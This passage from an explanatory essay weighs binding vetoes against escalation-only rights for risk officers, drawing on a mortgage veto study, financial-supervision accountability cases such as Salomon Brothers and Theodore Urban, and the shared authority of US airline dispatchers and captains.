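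Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem by predicting each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. Higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. This makes it less likely that a change of attitude at each bank explains the whole link, but companies of similar size also face similar regulation and markets, which could affect their risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that risk management and bank attitudes both matter, and that their effects are very hard to separate.

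Mortgage lenders offer a similar finding. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied American subprime lenders, which lent to borrowers with weak credit and sold many of the loans to investors. A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower carefully, because someone else will bear the loss. Keys and colleagues used differences in how easily lenders could sell their loans, and found that stronger risk management departments "partially alleviate" this problem. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, they measured strength by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and lenders where that share was larger had lower default rates. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Ellul and Yerramilli describe a similar measure by Keys and colleagues as capturing the power of the chief financial officer.)

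In related work, the same researchers compared borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620, which investors used as a rule-of-thumb cut-off. In *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, Keys, Piskorski and colleagues report that among loans with little documentation, lenders sold nearly twice as many just above the cut-off as just below it. The loans just above it were also more likely to go bad, despite the borrowers' slightly better credit scores. This is good evidence that easy sales made lenders careless, but weaker evidence about risk managers, because no similar cut-off determined which lenders paid theirs well. A lender that paid its risk managers well may also have trained its staff better or chosen its brokers more carefully.

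### A right to refuse mortgages

One study, Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), does examine a power to block. It uses about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank, where some loans needed a risk manager's approval and others did not. Berg's January 2014 working paper describes the procedure. A loan officer, whose pay depended on lending volume, entered the loan and borrower details. The bank's computer then gave the application a rating, with 1 the best, and calculated the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The officer could grant safer loans without further approval. Riskier ones, 11% of the applications, went to a risk manager on a fixed salary, who made the "final accept/reject decision", usually within a day or two.

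If the risk manager refused, the bank did not lend. Berg mentions no appeal, so within that 11% the risk manager apparently had a binding veto. The risk managers were also implicitly committed to accepting a certain share of applications, and accepted about 80%. That commitment would make it hard for a risk manager to refuse half the applications in a bad month, though it doesn't let anyone overrule a particular refusal.

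In May 2009 the bank extended the requirement to more loans, so we can compare the same kinds of loan with and without it. The table shows the share of loans for 90% to 100% of the property's value that defaulted within two years.

| Rating | February 2008 to April 2009 | May 2009 to September 2011 | Risk manager's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5.26% | 3.42% | Never required |
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | Never required |
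| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Required from May 2009 |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Required from May 2009 |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Required from May 2009 |

Defaults fell everywhere as the economy improved, but they fell much further where the risk managers had become involved. After May 2009, borrowers with a rating of 6 defaulted less often than those with a rating of 5, although they were riskier by the bank's own ratings. Berg estimated that risk managers' involvement cut the odds of default by about 59%, based on comparing the change in defaults among newly covered loans with the change among all the others. His estimate was about 66%, or 2.8 percentage points, when he compared loans on either side of the line between ratings 5 and 6.

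Loan officers had a reason to cheat, because entering a slightly higher income might move a borrower from 6 to 5 and avoid the risk manager. The bank kept the figures officers first entered, so Berg could check for this. When he classified loans by those figures, the estimated reduction was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 by the same method without the correction. The corrected estimate is less certain and meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

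The risk managers saw the same documents as the loan officers and never spoke to the borrowers, so they did not know more. The effect was also no larger where the loan officer was inexperienced or the borrower was new to the bank. Berg concludes that the effect came from the two groups' different incentives. In one of his examples, a couple with no savings wanted to buy an old house, and nobody had budgeted for the repairs. The loan officer had a reason to overlook that, and the risk manager refused the loan. A veto would be more useful if the risk manager had separate evidence, but this bank's veto seems to have worked without it.

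The risk managers may also have prevented bad loans without refusing them. Berg's slides from May 2014 compare the risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against proposed saints. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, but those who proposed one knew they would have to answer objections. A loan officer who dealt with the same risk manager every week would learn which applications were hopeless. Berg's estimates combine this deterrent effect with the effect of the refusals.

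Berg has less evidence about wrong blocks, because nobody can observe whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. As a rough calculation, suppose that 5 of every 100 borrowers would default if all of them got loans, and that the risk managers refuse 20 and halve the default rate among the other 80. Only 2 of those 80 then default, so the 20 refusals must include 3 borrowers who would have defaulted and 17 who would have repaid. The bank loses nearly six good loans for each default it avoids.

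The bank still profits from this. It expected to recover about 69% of such a loan after a default, and earned roughly 1% a year on one that was repaid. Over two years, avoiding the three defaults saves it 93% of the value of one loan, while losing the 17 customers costs it 34%. In his own estimate, Berg assumes that risk managers turn away a third of applications. The bank then loses nine good loans for each default avoided but still comes out ahead. Neither calculation includes the harm to families who would have repaid but did not get their house.

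### Veto or escalation

None of these studies compares a binding veto with an escalation-only right. Berg compares loans that needed a risk manager's approval with loans that no risk manager saw, so his result combines the benefits of adding a second reader with different incentives and of letting that reader refuse. If the risk managers could only have sent their objections to a branch director, the bank might have kept most of the improvement, or very little if the director was also paid by loan volume.

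A bank could test binding vetoes against escalation-only rights by making the risk manager's decision final for loans above a threshold, letting a senior manager override it for loans below, and comparing defaults on either side. When the back office votes against a loan, German banks already choose between refusing it and escalating it, so some of the necessary records may exist.

### Why mortgages are a poor guide to rare disasters

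Even a clear answer about mortgages would not settle the question for rockets or AI models. Berg could measure the effect of risk managers because the bank made many loans and a few per cent of them failed. If 5% of loans default without a veto and a veto halves that rate, a researcher needs about 900 loans with the veto and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1 launch in 100 causes serious harm, the same test needs about 4,700 launches under each design. A company with 20 launches a year would take more than 230 years to reach that number for just one design.

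The launches would also have to be comparable. Two mortgages with the same rating that cover the same share of the property's value are fairly alike, and the bank learns within two years whether its risk managers were right. A company releasing its first model of a new kind has no such rating, and its risk officer has had little chance to learn from past mistakes. That officer may be much less accurate than the risk managers in Berg's study, which weakens the case for a veto.

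The size of the possible harm, however, makes a stronger case for a veto over launches than over loans. The average loan that needed a risk manager's approval was about €139,000, so a default would cost the bank about €43,000. The bank can absorb many such losses and judge its procedure by the average result. A disastrous launch can do so much more harm that a veto may be worthwhile even if most of the officer's objections are wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of tail risk is less close to this kind of harm than it sounds, because it is an average over about 13 bad days a year on the stock market.

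The mortgage study also leaves out the pressure of an important launch, because a large bank's top executives have little reason to care whether a single mortgage is approved.

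## Who is accountable when the risk officer can say no

When a product injures its customers, directors, regulators and courts all want to know who decided to release it, whereas few people outside a bank ask who approved a single bad mortgage. Critics of a binding veto argue that it makes accountability for a launch less clear. In their view, whoever controls a decision should answer for it, and a binding veto gives the risk officer control of the launch decision. The officer would then answer for the launch, and the managers who built the product would stop treating its risk as their own. That would undo the three lines model, under which those managers remain responsible for the risk.

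### What a veto controls

People should answer for what they control, partly because someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to take care over it. That can include people without the final say. A product manager who hides a failed test from the chief executive has controlled part of what happened, even if the chief executive signed the approval.

A binding veto gives the officer only partial control, because the officer can block a launch but can't force one. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, the executive approved 85 and an officer with a binding veto blocked 19 of them. The officer alone decided those 19 and should answer for them, including the 16 or so that were safe. The other 66 products launched because both people agreed, and either could have stopped any of them.

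The managers also decide what to build, how much to test it, and whether to withdraw it when complaints arrive. An officer who approves a product in March has little control over a manager who switches to a cheaper supplier in June.

### Whether two people can both answer in full

The critics also need to assume that accountability is a fixed amount, so the business has less of it when the officer has more. But if a charity requires two signatures on every cheque and both treasurers sign one made out to a fraudster, neither can claim to be only half responsible.

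British bank supervisors apply the same principle to senior posts. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) statement *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), two people who share a post are each accountable for all of it. In one example, two heads of equal rank run a wholesale banking division, one concentrating on shares and the other on bonds, currencies and commodities. If the share traders break a rule, the regulator may ask both heads to show that they took reasonable steps, although it can consider how they divided the work. The PRA generally lets banks share a senior post but not split it into parts with separate owners, except for the post of head of operations and technology, which can be split.

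However, people who are all fully accountable on paper can still leave the work to one another. This happened at the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers in 1991, as *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund, Thomas W. Strauss* (1992) describes, a document from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Treasury let no bidder ask for more than 35% of the government bonds in an auction. In February, Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government bond desk, got round the limit by submitting bids in two customers' names without their knowledge. In late April he admitted to one of these bids, for $3.15 billion.

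Four executives discussed Mozer's admission that he had submitted a false bid. Donald Feuerstein, the chief legal officer, told the others that he thought the bid was a crime and that they had to report it. Nobody investigated Mozer or restricted his trading for almost three months, during which he submitted two more false bids. Mozer's direct boss, John Meriwether, thought his part was over once he had told the president, Thomas Strauss. Strauss expected Meriwether and Feuerstein to do whatever was necessary. Feuerstein expected the government to tell the firm how to investigate once the firm reported the bid. The chief executive, John Gutfreund, believed the others would handle it, and he didn't report the bid either.

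The Salomon case supports the critics' claim about psychology, because each additional responsible person gave the others one more reason to wait. A veto didn't cause the confusion, though, since Feuerstein could only advise. The SEC concluded that supervisors who learn of wrongdoing must define what needs doing and assign it to specific people. A company can do the same for launches. The product manager could be accountable for making sure that the product is safe enough and that the officer sees every test result, and the officer for reviewing the product competently. If the officer missed a fault, the manager would still have to explain why the team proposed a faulty product.

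Berg's mortgage study offers a little evidence on whether people stop taking care once someone else can refuse. When the bank gave risk managers the final decision on more loans, defaults on those loans fell. Loan officers may have become less careful, but the fall in defaults already includes any such effect, so it was too small to cancel the benefit.

### Overruling in private

An executive who has the final decision may still avoid answering for it. After overruling a risk officer in private, the executive can later claim that the warning was vague, or say truthfully that the risk officer reviewed the product. The officer's involvement then protects the person who ignored the advice. At HBOS, people were still disputing years later what Paul Moore had told the board.

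At Salomon, Feuerstein urged Strauss and Gutfreund several times in May and June to report the false bid. On 19 June the two men decided to delay the report further, at a meeting Feuerstein did not attend and nobody told him about. The directors did not learn of Mozer's admission until 8 August. Outsiders know what Feuerstein advised because the regulator investigated, but most overruled advice is never investigated this closely.

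Requiring executives to give written reasons when they overrule the risk officer would solve much of the problem of private overruling, and a company can require this as easily under an escalation-only right as under a veto. The problem is therefore mainly a reason to keep records rather than to grant a veto. A veto does make the record harder to skip, because a launch needs either the officer's approval or a formal override. Under an escalation-only right, a busy executive can leave a warning unanswered.

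An approval can be misleading too. If the chief executive calls a risk officer the night before a launch and the officer reluctantly signs, the file shows only that the officer agreed. An officer with a veto should be able to attach doubts and conditions to an approval, and to record who asked for the approval and when.

### What blame does to officers and product teams

An officer who is blamed for bad launches but gets no credit for good ones has a reason to block too much. Suppose a product will earn the company $1 million if it is safe and cost it $20 million if it causes serious harm. The company gains on average from launching if the chance of harm is below about 4.8%. The officer would lose a job worth $600,000 after approving a harmful product, but blocking a launch would only lead to some unpleasant meetings, which the officer would pay $5,000 to avoid. The officer therefore does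 better by blocking whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.8%.

At a 2% chance of harm, the launch is worth $580,000 to the company on average, but the officer blocks it. Nobody later discovers the mistake, because the company never sees whether the launch would have caused harm.

The officer can also be too lenient. If the chief executive sets the officer's bonus and a block reduces it by $40,000, the officer will approve any launch with less than about a 6.7% chance of harm, including some that the company should stop. The company's own threshold may also be wrong. If the harm would cost customers another $80 million, the launch is worthwhile for everyone combined only below about a 1% chance of harm, so an officer who seems too cautious to the company would be using nearly the right threshold for the public.

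The failures at Credit Suisse and elsewhere mostly involved risk officers who blocked too little. But we can't tell from these cases whether officers more often block too little or too much, because nobody holds an inquiry into good products that a company turned down.

Paying the officer a share of the profit from good launches would bring back the conflict of interest that the separate post is meant to avoid. The bank Berg studied discouraged risk managers from being overcautious by expecting them to accept a certain share of applications. That makes sense for thousands of similar mortgages, but a quota could pressure an officer to approve a dangerous rocket. For rare launches, a company could have outside experts review both blocks and approvals, judging the officer's reasoning by what was known at the time. An officer who approved a product after a careful review shouldn't lose the job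 only because an unlikely fault appeared.

Product teams may also leave safety to the risk officer. Suppose a team's product has a 10% chance of a serious fault, which would cost the team $1 million if it reached customers. Tests that would certainly find the fault cost $50,000, so the team runs them to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. The company then appoints a risk officer with a veto, who catches 70% of such faults at no cost to the team. The expected loss without testing falls to $30,000, which is less than the tests cost, so the team stops testing. About 3 products in 100 now reach customers with a serious fault, up from none.

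The effect can be weaker with an escalation-only right. If executives act on only 60% of the officer's warnings, the team's expected loss is $58,000 and it still pays to test. The critics are therefore right that a veto can make a team careless, at least when the faults the officer finds cost the team nothing. In this example, the team would start testing again if each fault the officer caught cost it more than about $286,000, for instance through a long delay. A simpler remedy, which a veto makes easier to enforce, is for the officer to refuse to review any product until the team submits its own test results, signed by a named manager.

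### When an American adviser becomes a supervisor

American securities law makes a brokerage firm's supervisors liable if they fail to reasonably supervise someone who then breaks the law. The rule covers employees' conduct rather than launches, but it has led to the fullest official discussion of what an adviser is accountable for.

The three Salomon executives above Mozer settled without admitting or denying the findings. Gutfreund paid $100,000 and agreed never again to be chairman or chief executive of a securities firm. Strauss paid $75,000 and Meriwether $50,000, and both accepted suspensions. The SEC did not charge Feuerstein but used his case to explain when legal and compliance staff count as supervisors. They do if they have enough "responsibility, ability or authority" to influence the behavior of the employee in question, but not because of their job titles alone.

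Feuerstein met that test because executives had brought him in to help manage the problem and had relied on him to direct the firm's response to earlier misconduct. The SEC wrote that an adviser in that position should take active steps, such as directing an investigation or recommending limits on the employee, and then check that someone carries them out. If managers do nothing, the adviser should consider going to the board, resigning or telling the regulators.

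The test refers to ability as well as authority, so an influential adviser can be liable without having a right to stop anything. Theodore Urban, general counsel and head of compliance at the brokerage Ferris, Baker Watts, was in that position. In December 2004, he recommended firing Stephen Glantz, one of the firm's brokers, after compliance staff telephoned some of Glantz's customers and found that they knew little about the trades in their accounts. Glantz later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

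The decision was up to Louis Akers, whose retail sales department brought in at least 70% of the firm's revenue. Glantz was on track to be the firm's second most productive broker that year. Akers refused to fire him and promised to supervise him personally, but did not. The managers below Akers had also left supervising Glantz to each other. Glantz's branch manager said that part of Glantz's business was the responsibility of the head of institutional sales, who, Glantz testified, had refused to supervise him.

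The SEC's enforcement staff charged Urban in 2009 with failing to supervise Glantz. They argued that he should have gone to the board and, if it did nothing, resigned and told the regulators. They sought a $100,000 penalty for each failure and a bar on supervisory work. Administrative law judge Brenda Murray decided in the SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2010) that Urban was Glantz's supervisor, although he had none of the usual powers over brokers. Colleagues treated his legal opinions as authoritative, and most departments followed his recommendations, though retail sales did not. Earlier SEC decisions had also established that someone can be a supervisor even if a superior can overrule them.

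Murray nevertheless dismissed the case because Urban had acted reasonably. The chief executive deferred to Akers, and four of the twelve other directors worked for Akers, so appealing to the board would have been futile. Murray described Urban as the only manager who had tried to deal with Glantz. An expert witness, DeMuro, argued that if Urban had had the power to fire Glantz, he would have used it in December 2004 instead of writing a memorandum.

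The case then went to the Commission. Three members did not take part and the other two disagreed, so the SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2012) dismissed the proceeding. Under the SEC's rules, the split left the judge's decision "of no effect", including her finding that Urban was a supervisor. By then, according to InvestmentNews' *Lawyer who spotted broker fraud rewarded with SEC ordeal* (2012), he had been through a five-year investigation and had lost money, work and reputation.

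The law firm Akin Gump reports that many commentators thought the case penalised Urban for doing his job and would discourage the people best placed to prevent violations. A cautious lawyer could conclude from the case that it is safest to give narrow legal advice and stay out of management's response. Cleary Gottlieb, another law firm, describes widespread industry concern about the judge's broad definition of a supervisor.

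One argument for keeping risk officers advisory is that an adviser can speak freely because someone else will answer for the decision. Urban's case weakens this argument because he bore much of the risk of liability without the power to remove the broker, Glantz. The power to suspend Glantz would have made Urban more clearly a supervisor, but it would also have let him prevent the later trades. A legislature that doesn't want risk officers to have that power could instead limit their liability to the quality of their advice.

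### Britain's chief risk function

British law gives the chief risk officer a personal responsibility, with or without a veto. The senior managers regime, which began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, identifies the people who run a bank and what each is responsible for. The chief risk function (SMF4) is one of its executive posts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires banks, building societies and the largest investment firms to have a chief risk officer where that is proportionate to their business. It does not expect a bank with assets of £250 million or less to have many senior managers beyond a chief executive, a finance chief and a chair. The PRA approves each chief risk officer before the appointment, with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority.

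When a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, regulators can penalise the senior manager responsible for that part of the business if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The chief executive, the head of a large business division and the chief risk officer may therefore each have to answer for the same failure, within their own responsibilities. Accountability in this system is not a fixed amount to be shared out, contrary to the critics' argument. But what counts as reasonable depends on what the manager had the power to do. A chief risk officer who could have blocked a product but approved it would presumably have more to explain than one who opposed it and could only warn the board.

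In April 2026 the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposed letting the regulators exempt some senior appointments from their approval. The bank would check these candidates itself and notify the regulators. These managers would have the same duties as those the regulators approve. The change needs an Act of Parliament. According to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), a general bill on financial regulation had passed the House of Lords and was in the Commons in late November.

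EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the regulators opened consultations on their next set of changes on 22 October. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) announced that far fewer roles would face enhanced checks. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that some lawyers have warned this could let unsuitable people in. If banks only had to notify regulators when they appointed a chief risk officer, the officer would still be personally accountable, but nobody outside the bank would have to approve the appointment beforehand, even if the chief executive had chosen someone unlikely to say no.

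### One harmful launch under each design

Suppose a company plans to sell an electric bicycle. In tests, 2 of 400 battery packs overheat while charging, and the risk officer objects. The company eventually launches the bicycle, and battery fires injure 11 customers. The table assumes that the company keeps proper records and that a product safety regulator investigates.

| Design | How the bicycle reached customers | Who must explain what, and to whom |
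|---|---|---|
| Escalation-only right | The chief executive heard the objection and launched anyway | The chief executive tells the board and the regulator why the test results did not justify waiting. The officer shows the board that the warning was clear and early enough. |
| Suspensive hold | The board discussed the objection and did not forbid the launch | The directors tell the regulator and shareholders why they let it proceed. The chief executive tells the board why management still wanted to launch. |
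| Overridable veto | A committee of outside directors lifted the block | The members who voted to lift it tell the full board and the regulator which ground they relied on and what evidence supported it. The officer shows them that the objection included all the test results. |
| Binding veto | The officer withdrew the objection after engineers changed the charger | The officer tells the board and the regulator why the new charger seemed to solve the problem. The chief executive tells them whether anyone put pressure on the officer. |

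Under all four designs, the product manager must also tell the chief executive and the regulator why the batteries caught fire and whether the officer received every test result. This is true even under the binding veto, when a manager may be tempted to answer that the officer approved the bicycle.

The officer's own position changes most. Under the first three designs, the officer can point to an objection that someone else set aside. The officer loses that defence under a binding veto, because the bicycle could not have launched without their agreement. Some risk officers may therefore prefer an escalation-only right, because it puts their warning on record. That preference is understandable, but it is little evidence of which design would have kept the bicycle off the market.

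The explanations also depend on what each person knew. If the product manager had left a third overheated battery out of the test report, the officer would have approved the new charger on false evidence. The manager would then have the most to answer for, but the board could still ask the officer why the review relied entirely on the manager's figures.

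## Shared authority between airline dispatchers and captains

A scheduled flight by an American airline normally needs the agreement of the captain (the "pilot in command" in the regulations) and the aircraft dispatcher. The dispatcher is a licensed airline employee on the ground who plans the route and fuel and follows the flight until it lands. Either can veto the departure if they think the flight is unsafe. Airlines have worked this way since 1937. Rosenkrans (2016), in *Operational Control*, put the number of dispatchers at about 21,000 across 47 US airlines.

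### Before departure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces Part 121 of the US aviation regulations. Section 121.533, in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them believes it can't operate safely as planned.

Two other rules settle who wins an argument, which joint responsibility alone could leave unclear. Section 121.593, in eCFR's *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, forbids anyone to start a domestic flight without a dispatcher's specific authorisation, except after a planned stop of an hour or less. Under section 121.663, in eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the captain and the dispatcher may sign the document that sets out the flight's conditions only if both believe the flight can be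 made safely.

Suppose a flight is due to leave Chicago at 5 p.m. and reach Boston a little over two hours later. At noon the forecast for Boston is for a cloud base of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles for an hour either side of the arrival time, so the dispatcher doesn't have to name an alternate airport. At 3 p.m. the forecast cloud base drops to 1,000 feet, so the dispatcher names Hartford as an alternate and adds the fuel to reach it. By 4 p.m. the forecasts for both Boston and Hartford are marginal. The rules now require a second alternate, and the dispatcher adds Albany.

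The plan meets every numerical limit and the captain is content with it. But the dispatcher sees a line of storms moving faster than forecast and thinks it could close all three airports at once, so the dispatcher doesn't sign and the aircraft stays at the gate. It would also stay there if only the captain were worried.

An operations manager who urgently needs a flight to leave can't sign for it in the dispatcher's place. The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016) says airlines must not let business objectives override the safety concerns of the captain or the dispatcher. A dispatcher can let someone else sign for a particular flight but can't hand over the authority to dispatch it. Managers can cancel flights in advance without consulting the dispatcher, for reasons such as a shortage of resources. The captain, the dispatcher and the managers can therefore each stop a flight,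 but none of them can authorize it alone.

Before departure, each signatory has a binding veto, because the rules name nobody inside the airline who can override a refusal. The obvious way around a dispatcher's veto is to find a more willing dispatcher. The original rules, the Bureau of Air Commerce's *Scheduled Airline Rules (Interstate)* (1937), partly prevented this by forbidding a captain to ask another dispatcher after one had refused. The ban applied to captains, so it didn't clearly stop a manager from replacing the dispatcher, though the replacement would also have to believe that the flight was safe.

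### In the air

The balance of authority changes after takeoff because the aircraft can no longer wait safely on the ground while the dispatcher and captain settle a disagreement. Somebody has to choose between continuing, diverting and turning back, and the aircraft burns fuel while they decide.

Suppose the storms weaken, the captain and dispatcher both sign the release at 6 p.m., and an hour into the flight fog starts to form at Boston. Under section 121.627, the captain may not continue towards Boston if either of them believes the flight can't be completed safely. Usually they would agree on Hartford and amend the release, which again needs the consent of both. However, the captain may continue to Boston if the captain believes there is no safer course. If the storms have re-formed over Hartford and Albany, Boston in fog might be the best airport left, and continuing there would count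 as an emergency.

In an emergency that needs an immediate decision, section 121.557 lets the captain take any action they consider necessary and depart from the regulations as far as safety requires. The captain must keep air traffic control and the dispatch centre informed, and must send the FAA a written report of any deviation, through the airline's operations manager, within ten days of returning to home base. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must tell the captain, find out what the captain has decided and have the decision recorded.

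The dispatcher can declare an emergency and act alone only if the captain is out of contact. When asked whether that power went further, the regulator replied that a dispatcher can't declare an in-flight emergency against the captain's decision (FAA, 2010).

Once the aircraft is flying, therefore, only the captain can override the dispatcher's veto, and only on one ground. An account of any rule the captain broke goes to a regulator outside the airline. Continuing to Boston just to keep to the timetable would not qualify as grounds for an override.

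### The crash and the law

Histories of dispatching usually begin with the crash of TWA Flight 6 on 6 May 1935. *History of Aircraft Dispatchers in the United States* (Laster, 2023) describes how the aircraft left Albuquerque for Kansas City with a faulty radio, so the crew could not answer the ground. The dispatcher told the captain to continue because another TWA aircraft had just landed at Kansas City. By the time Flight 6 got there, the weather had fallen below the landing limits and the aircraft had less than 45 minutes of fuel left. The dispatcher then suggested an airport in Iowa that was too far to reach. The captain tried to get below the cloud near Kirksville, Missouri, and hit the ground. Five people died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico.

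The Bureau of Air Commerce, which then regulated the airlines, blamed the pilot, TWA's ground staff and the government's weather forecast. It found, according to extracts in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, that staff at Albuquerque should have recalled the aircraft when they couldn't establish two-way contact, and that staff at Kansas City should have sent it elsewhere while it still had enough fuel.

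TWA disagreed. Its president, Jack Frye, told a Senate inquiry that the Kansas City radio beam had been off while the aircraft was overhead in fog (Time, *Transport Safety Search*). A Senate committee also blamed faulty navigation aids (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Douglas DC-2-112 NC13785, Monday 6 May 1935*). It is therefore disputed whether a better dispatcher could have prevented the crash.

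The mutual veto was already in the Bureau of Air Commerce's airline rules when they took effect on 1 November 1937. Those rules required a dispatcher's authority for every scheduled flight, and allowed the dispatcher and captain to sign only when both believed the flight was safe. On the same day, Bureau of Air Commerce's *Airline Dispatcher Rating* (1937) introduced a federal certificate for dispatchers, which the government could suspend or revoke. The law usually linked to the crash is U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), which created a new aviation authority and an independent board to investigate accidents. But it dates from 23 June 1938, too late to have created the mutual veto. *History of Airline Operational Control*, by the dispatchers' union PAFCA, links the crash to the 1937 regulations instead, which fits the dates.

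An earlier accident supports licensing more directly. In December 1934 an American Airlines dispatcher cleared a flight to return to Albany, into the path of a blizzard. The plane crashed, but everyone survived. The Bureau blamed the airline for not having a competent dispatcher on duty, although Laster thinks poor forecasting was the more likely reason for the mistake.

Airlines had begun to change before the rules did. After the 1935 crash, TWA gave its pilots flight plans with fuel checks and named alternate airports, and made about a dozen of its best pilots chief dispatchers. Many of its earlier dispatchers had come from clerical jobs and couldn't interpret the information they received. By 1940, American Airlines' policy was that "either man can cancel a flight on his single authority", according to a book that Laster quotes.

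Dispatchers gained more power over flights already in the air after a United Air Lines aircraft hit a mountain in Utah in November 1940. A navigation beacon had malfunctioned, and static had drowned out the dispatcher's messages. Regulators then authorised dispatchers to send a flight to another airport if they judged that it couldn't safely continue, subject to the captain's emergency authority.

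### Why airlines can live with two vetoes

Wrongly blocking a flight costs far less than a crash. Suppose an airline plans 1,000 flights on a stormy day and its dispatchers hold back 5 that would have been safe. If each delay costs $20,000, the mistakes cost $100,000. If a crash would cost $1 billion, the dispatchers' veto pays for itself by preventing one crash in every 10,000 such days. The delayed passengers usually still reach their destination, a few hours late. A company that cancels a product after two years' work loses much more than an airline that delays a flight.

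The rules also settle many cases before anyone has to use judgement. If the forecast at the arrival time is below the authorised minimum for landing, the dispatcher can't release a flight that will land by instruments, whatever the captain thinks. The dispatcher and captain argue only about flights that pass the numerical tests. A dispatcher who refuses one of those flights has to point to something specific that the captain can check, such as the speed of the storms.

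The dispatcher and the captain can both follow that argument because they are trained for it and have the same information. In 1937 a dispatcher had to know the aircraft's fuel consumption and the weather particular to each route, had to fly the route at least once every six months, and could not work more than ten hours in a row. Today the dispatcher must be thoroughly familiar with the weather before releasing a flight, and must give the captain all available reports and forecasts that may affect safety. A captain can't hide a storm from the dispatcher the way a product team can hide a failed test from a risk officer.

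Even when the dispatcher and captain share all their information, a second opinion can be useful because their situations differ. A 1937 article in the magazine *Aviation*, which Laster quotes, described the dispatcher as "sitting apart from the immediate stress and strain of flying the airplane". The dispatcher can compare reports from several aircraft, while the captain can see the sky ahead and feel how the aircraft is handling.

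Dispatchers also get more practice. One who releases 30 flights a shift and works 200 shifts a year makes 6,000 release decisions, whereas a company might launch 20 products in that time. Dispatchers can also learn from their refusals. One who holds a flight because of fog forecast in Boston can check two hours later whether the forecast was right, whereas a bank never finds out whether a borrower it turned away would have repaid. But even if the fog came, that doesn't prove the flight would have crashed, since the crew might have diverted safely.

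### Agreeing too easily

In its guidance, the FAA describes joint responsibility as a way to reduce errors by making the dispatcher and captain coordinate closely. Several accidents happened because the two coordinated badly or because one deferred to the other.

In November 1938, a year after the rules took effect, a United dispatcher in Oakland agreed with a government forecaster that a flight from Medford, Oregon, should not leave because of the weather. After a telephone call with the captain and the airline's station manager at Medford, the dispatcher changed his mind and released it. Ice and radio interference kept the crew from finding their position. A second dispatcher, who had taken over at midnight, didn't ask how much fuel was left until an hour after the flight was due. The aircraft ran out of fuel and came down in the sea, and five of the seven people on board died.

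Laster's account doesn't establish whether the station manager pressed for the flight or just supplied information. Either way, the dispatcher had the power to refuse and gave up a sound objection after one conversation. A rule that the dispatcher and captain must both believe a flight is safe protects passengers only if the more doubtful of the two doesn't give in.

Deference was clearer in the case of Braniff Flight 250, which broke up near a line of thunderstorms on its way to Omaha in August 1966, killing 42 people. The airline's dispatchers knew that one Braniff crew had delayed takeoff because of the weather at Omaha and that another had diverted to avoid the storms, but they didn't tell the crew of Flight 250. The dispatcher testified that he probably wouldn't pass on a severe weather warning to crews in the area, because they could judge the weather better than he could. Sah and Stiglitz's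 model predicts this leniency when each reviewer relies on the other. The dispatcher's view was reasonable up to a point, since the aircraft had weather radar, but radar couldn't show the crew turbulence or what other captains had decided.

Sharing information can also lead a dispatcher and a captain into the same mistake. In July 1971 a Pan American dispatcher in San Francisco planned a Boeing 747's takeoff on a runway that had closed earlier that day. When the crew asked to change runways, the dispatcher relied on the airline's manual, which listed the new runway as 9,500 feet long. The first 1,000 feet were unusable, but both sides trusted the manual, so requiring two signatures did not catch the error. The crew changed the wing flaps for the new runway but not the takeoff speeds, and the aircraft struck the approach lights beyond the runway's end. Pieces of metal came through the cabin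 floor and badly injured two passengers. The crew returned to San Francisco, where the aircraft landed hard and veered off the runway, and eight passengers were seriously injured on the escape slides.

A dispatcher may also have too many flights to watch. In April 1941 an Eastern Air Lines aircraft flew into violent turbulence and crashed in Florida. Another crew had asked an airline ground agent to warn the flight, but the agent, who wasn't a dispatcher, only told it to stand by. The responsible dispatcher was in New York, about 1,250 miles from the end of the route, and investigators found that one person there couldn't supervise so many aircraft. Eastern opened dispatch offices in Miami and Atlanta soon afterwards. Dispatchers were still reporting overload, as well as miscommunication and technical failures, in the voluntary safety reports that Rosenkrans reviewed in 2016.

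### Pressure to keep flying

Dispatchers are less independent of the business than a bank's risk officer is supposed to be. They work for the airline, and the FAA lets them also assign aircraft, schedule crews or deal with customer service, provided these duties don't interfere with controlling flights. In the early 1930s, airline dispatchers directed traffic at some busy airports, where each wanted their own airline's flights to arrive on time. The federal government took over that job in 1937.

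The pressure can therefore come through the dispatcher. On 31 January 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 reported trouble with the controls in the tail and wanted to divert to Los Angeles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the airline's dispatch staff appeared to have tried to influence them to continue to San Francisco. The captain chose Los Angeles, but a damaged part in the tail failed before the aircraft could land, killing all 88 people on board. The crash was caused by poor maintenance rather than the conversation with dispatch, but the NTSB still recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

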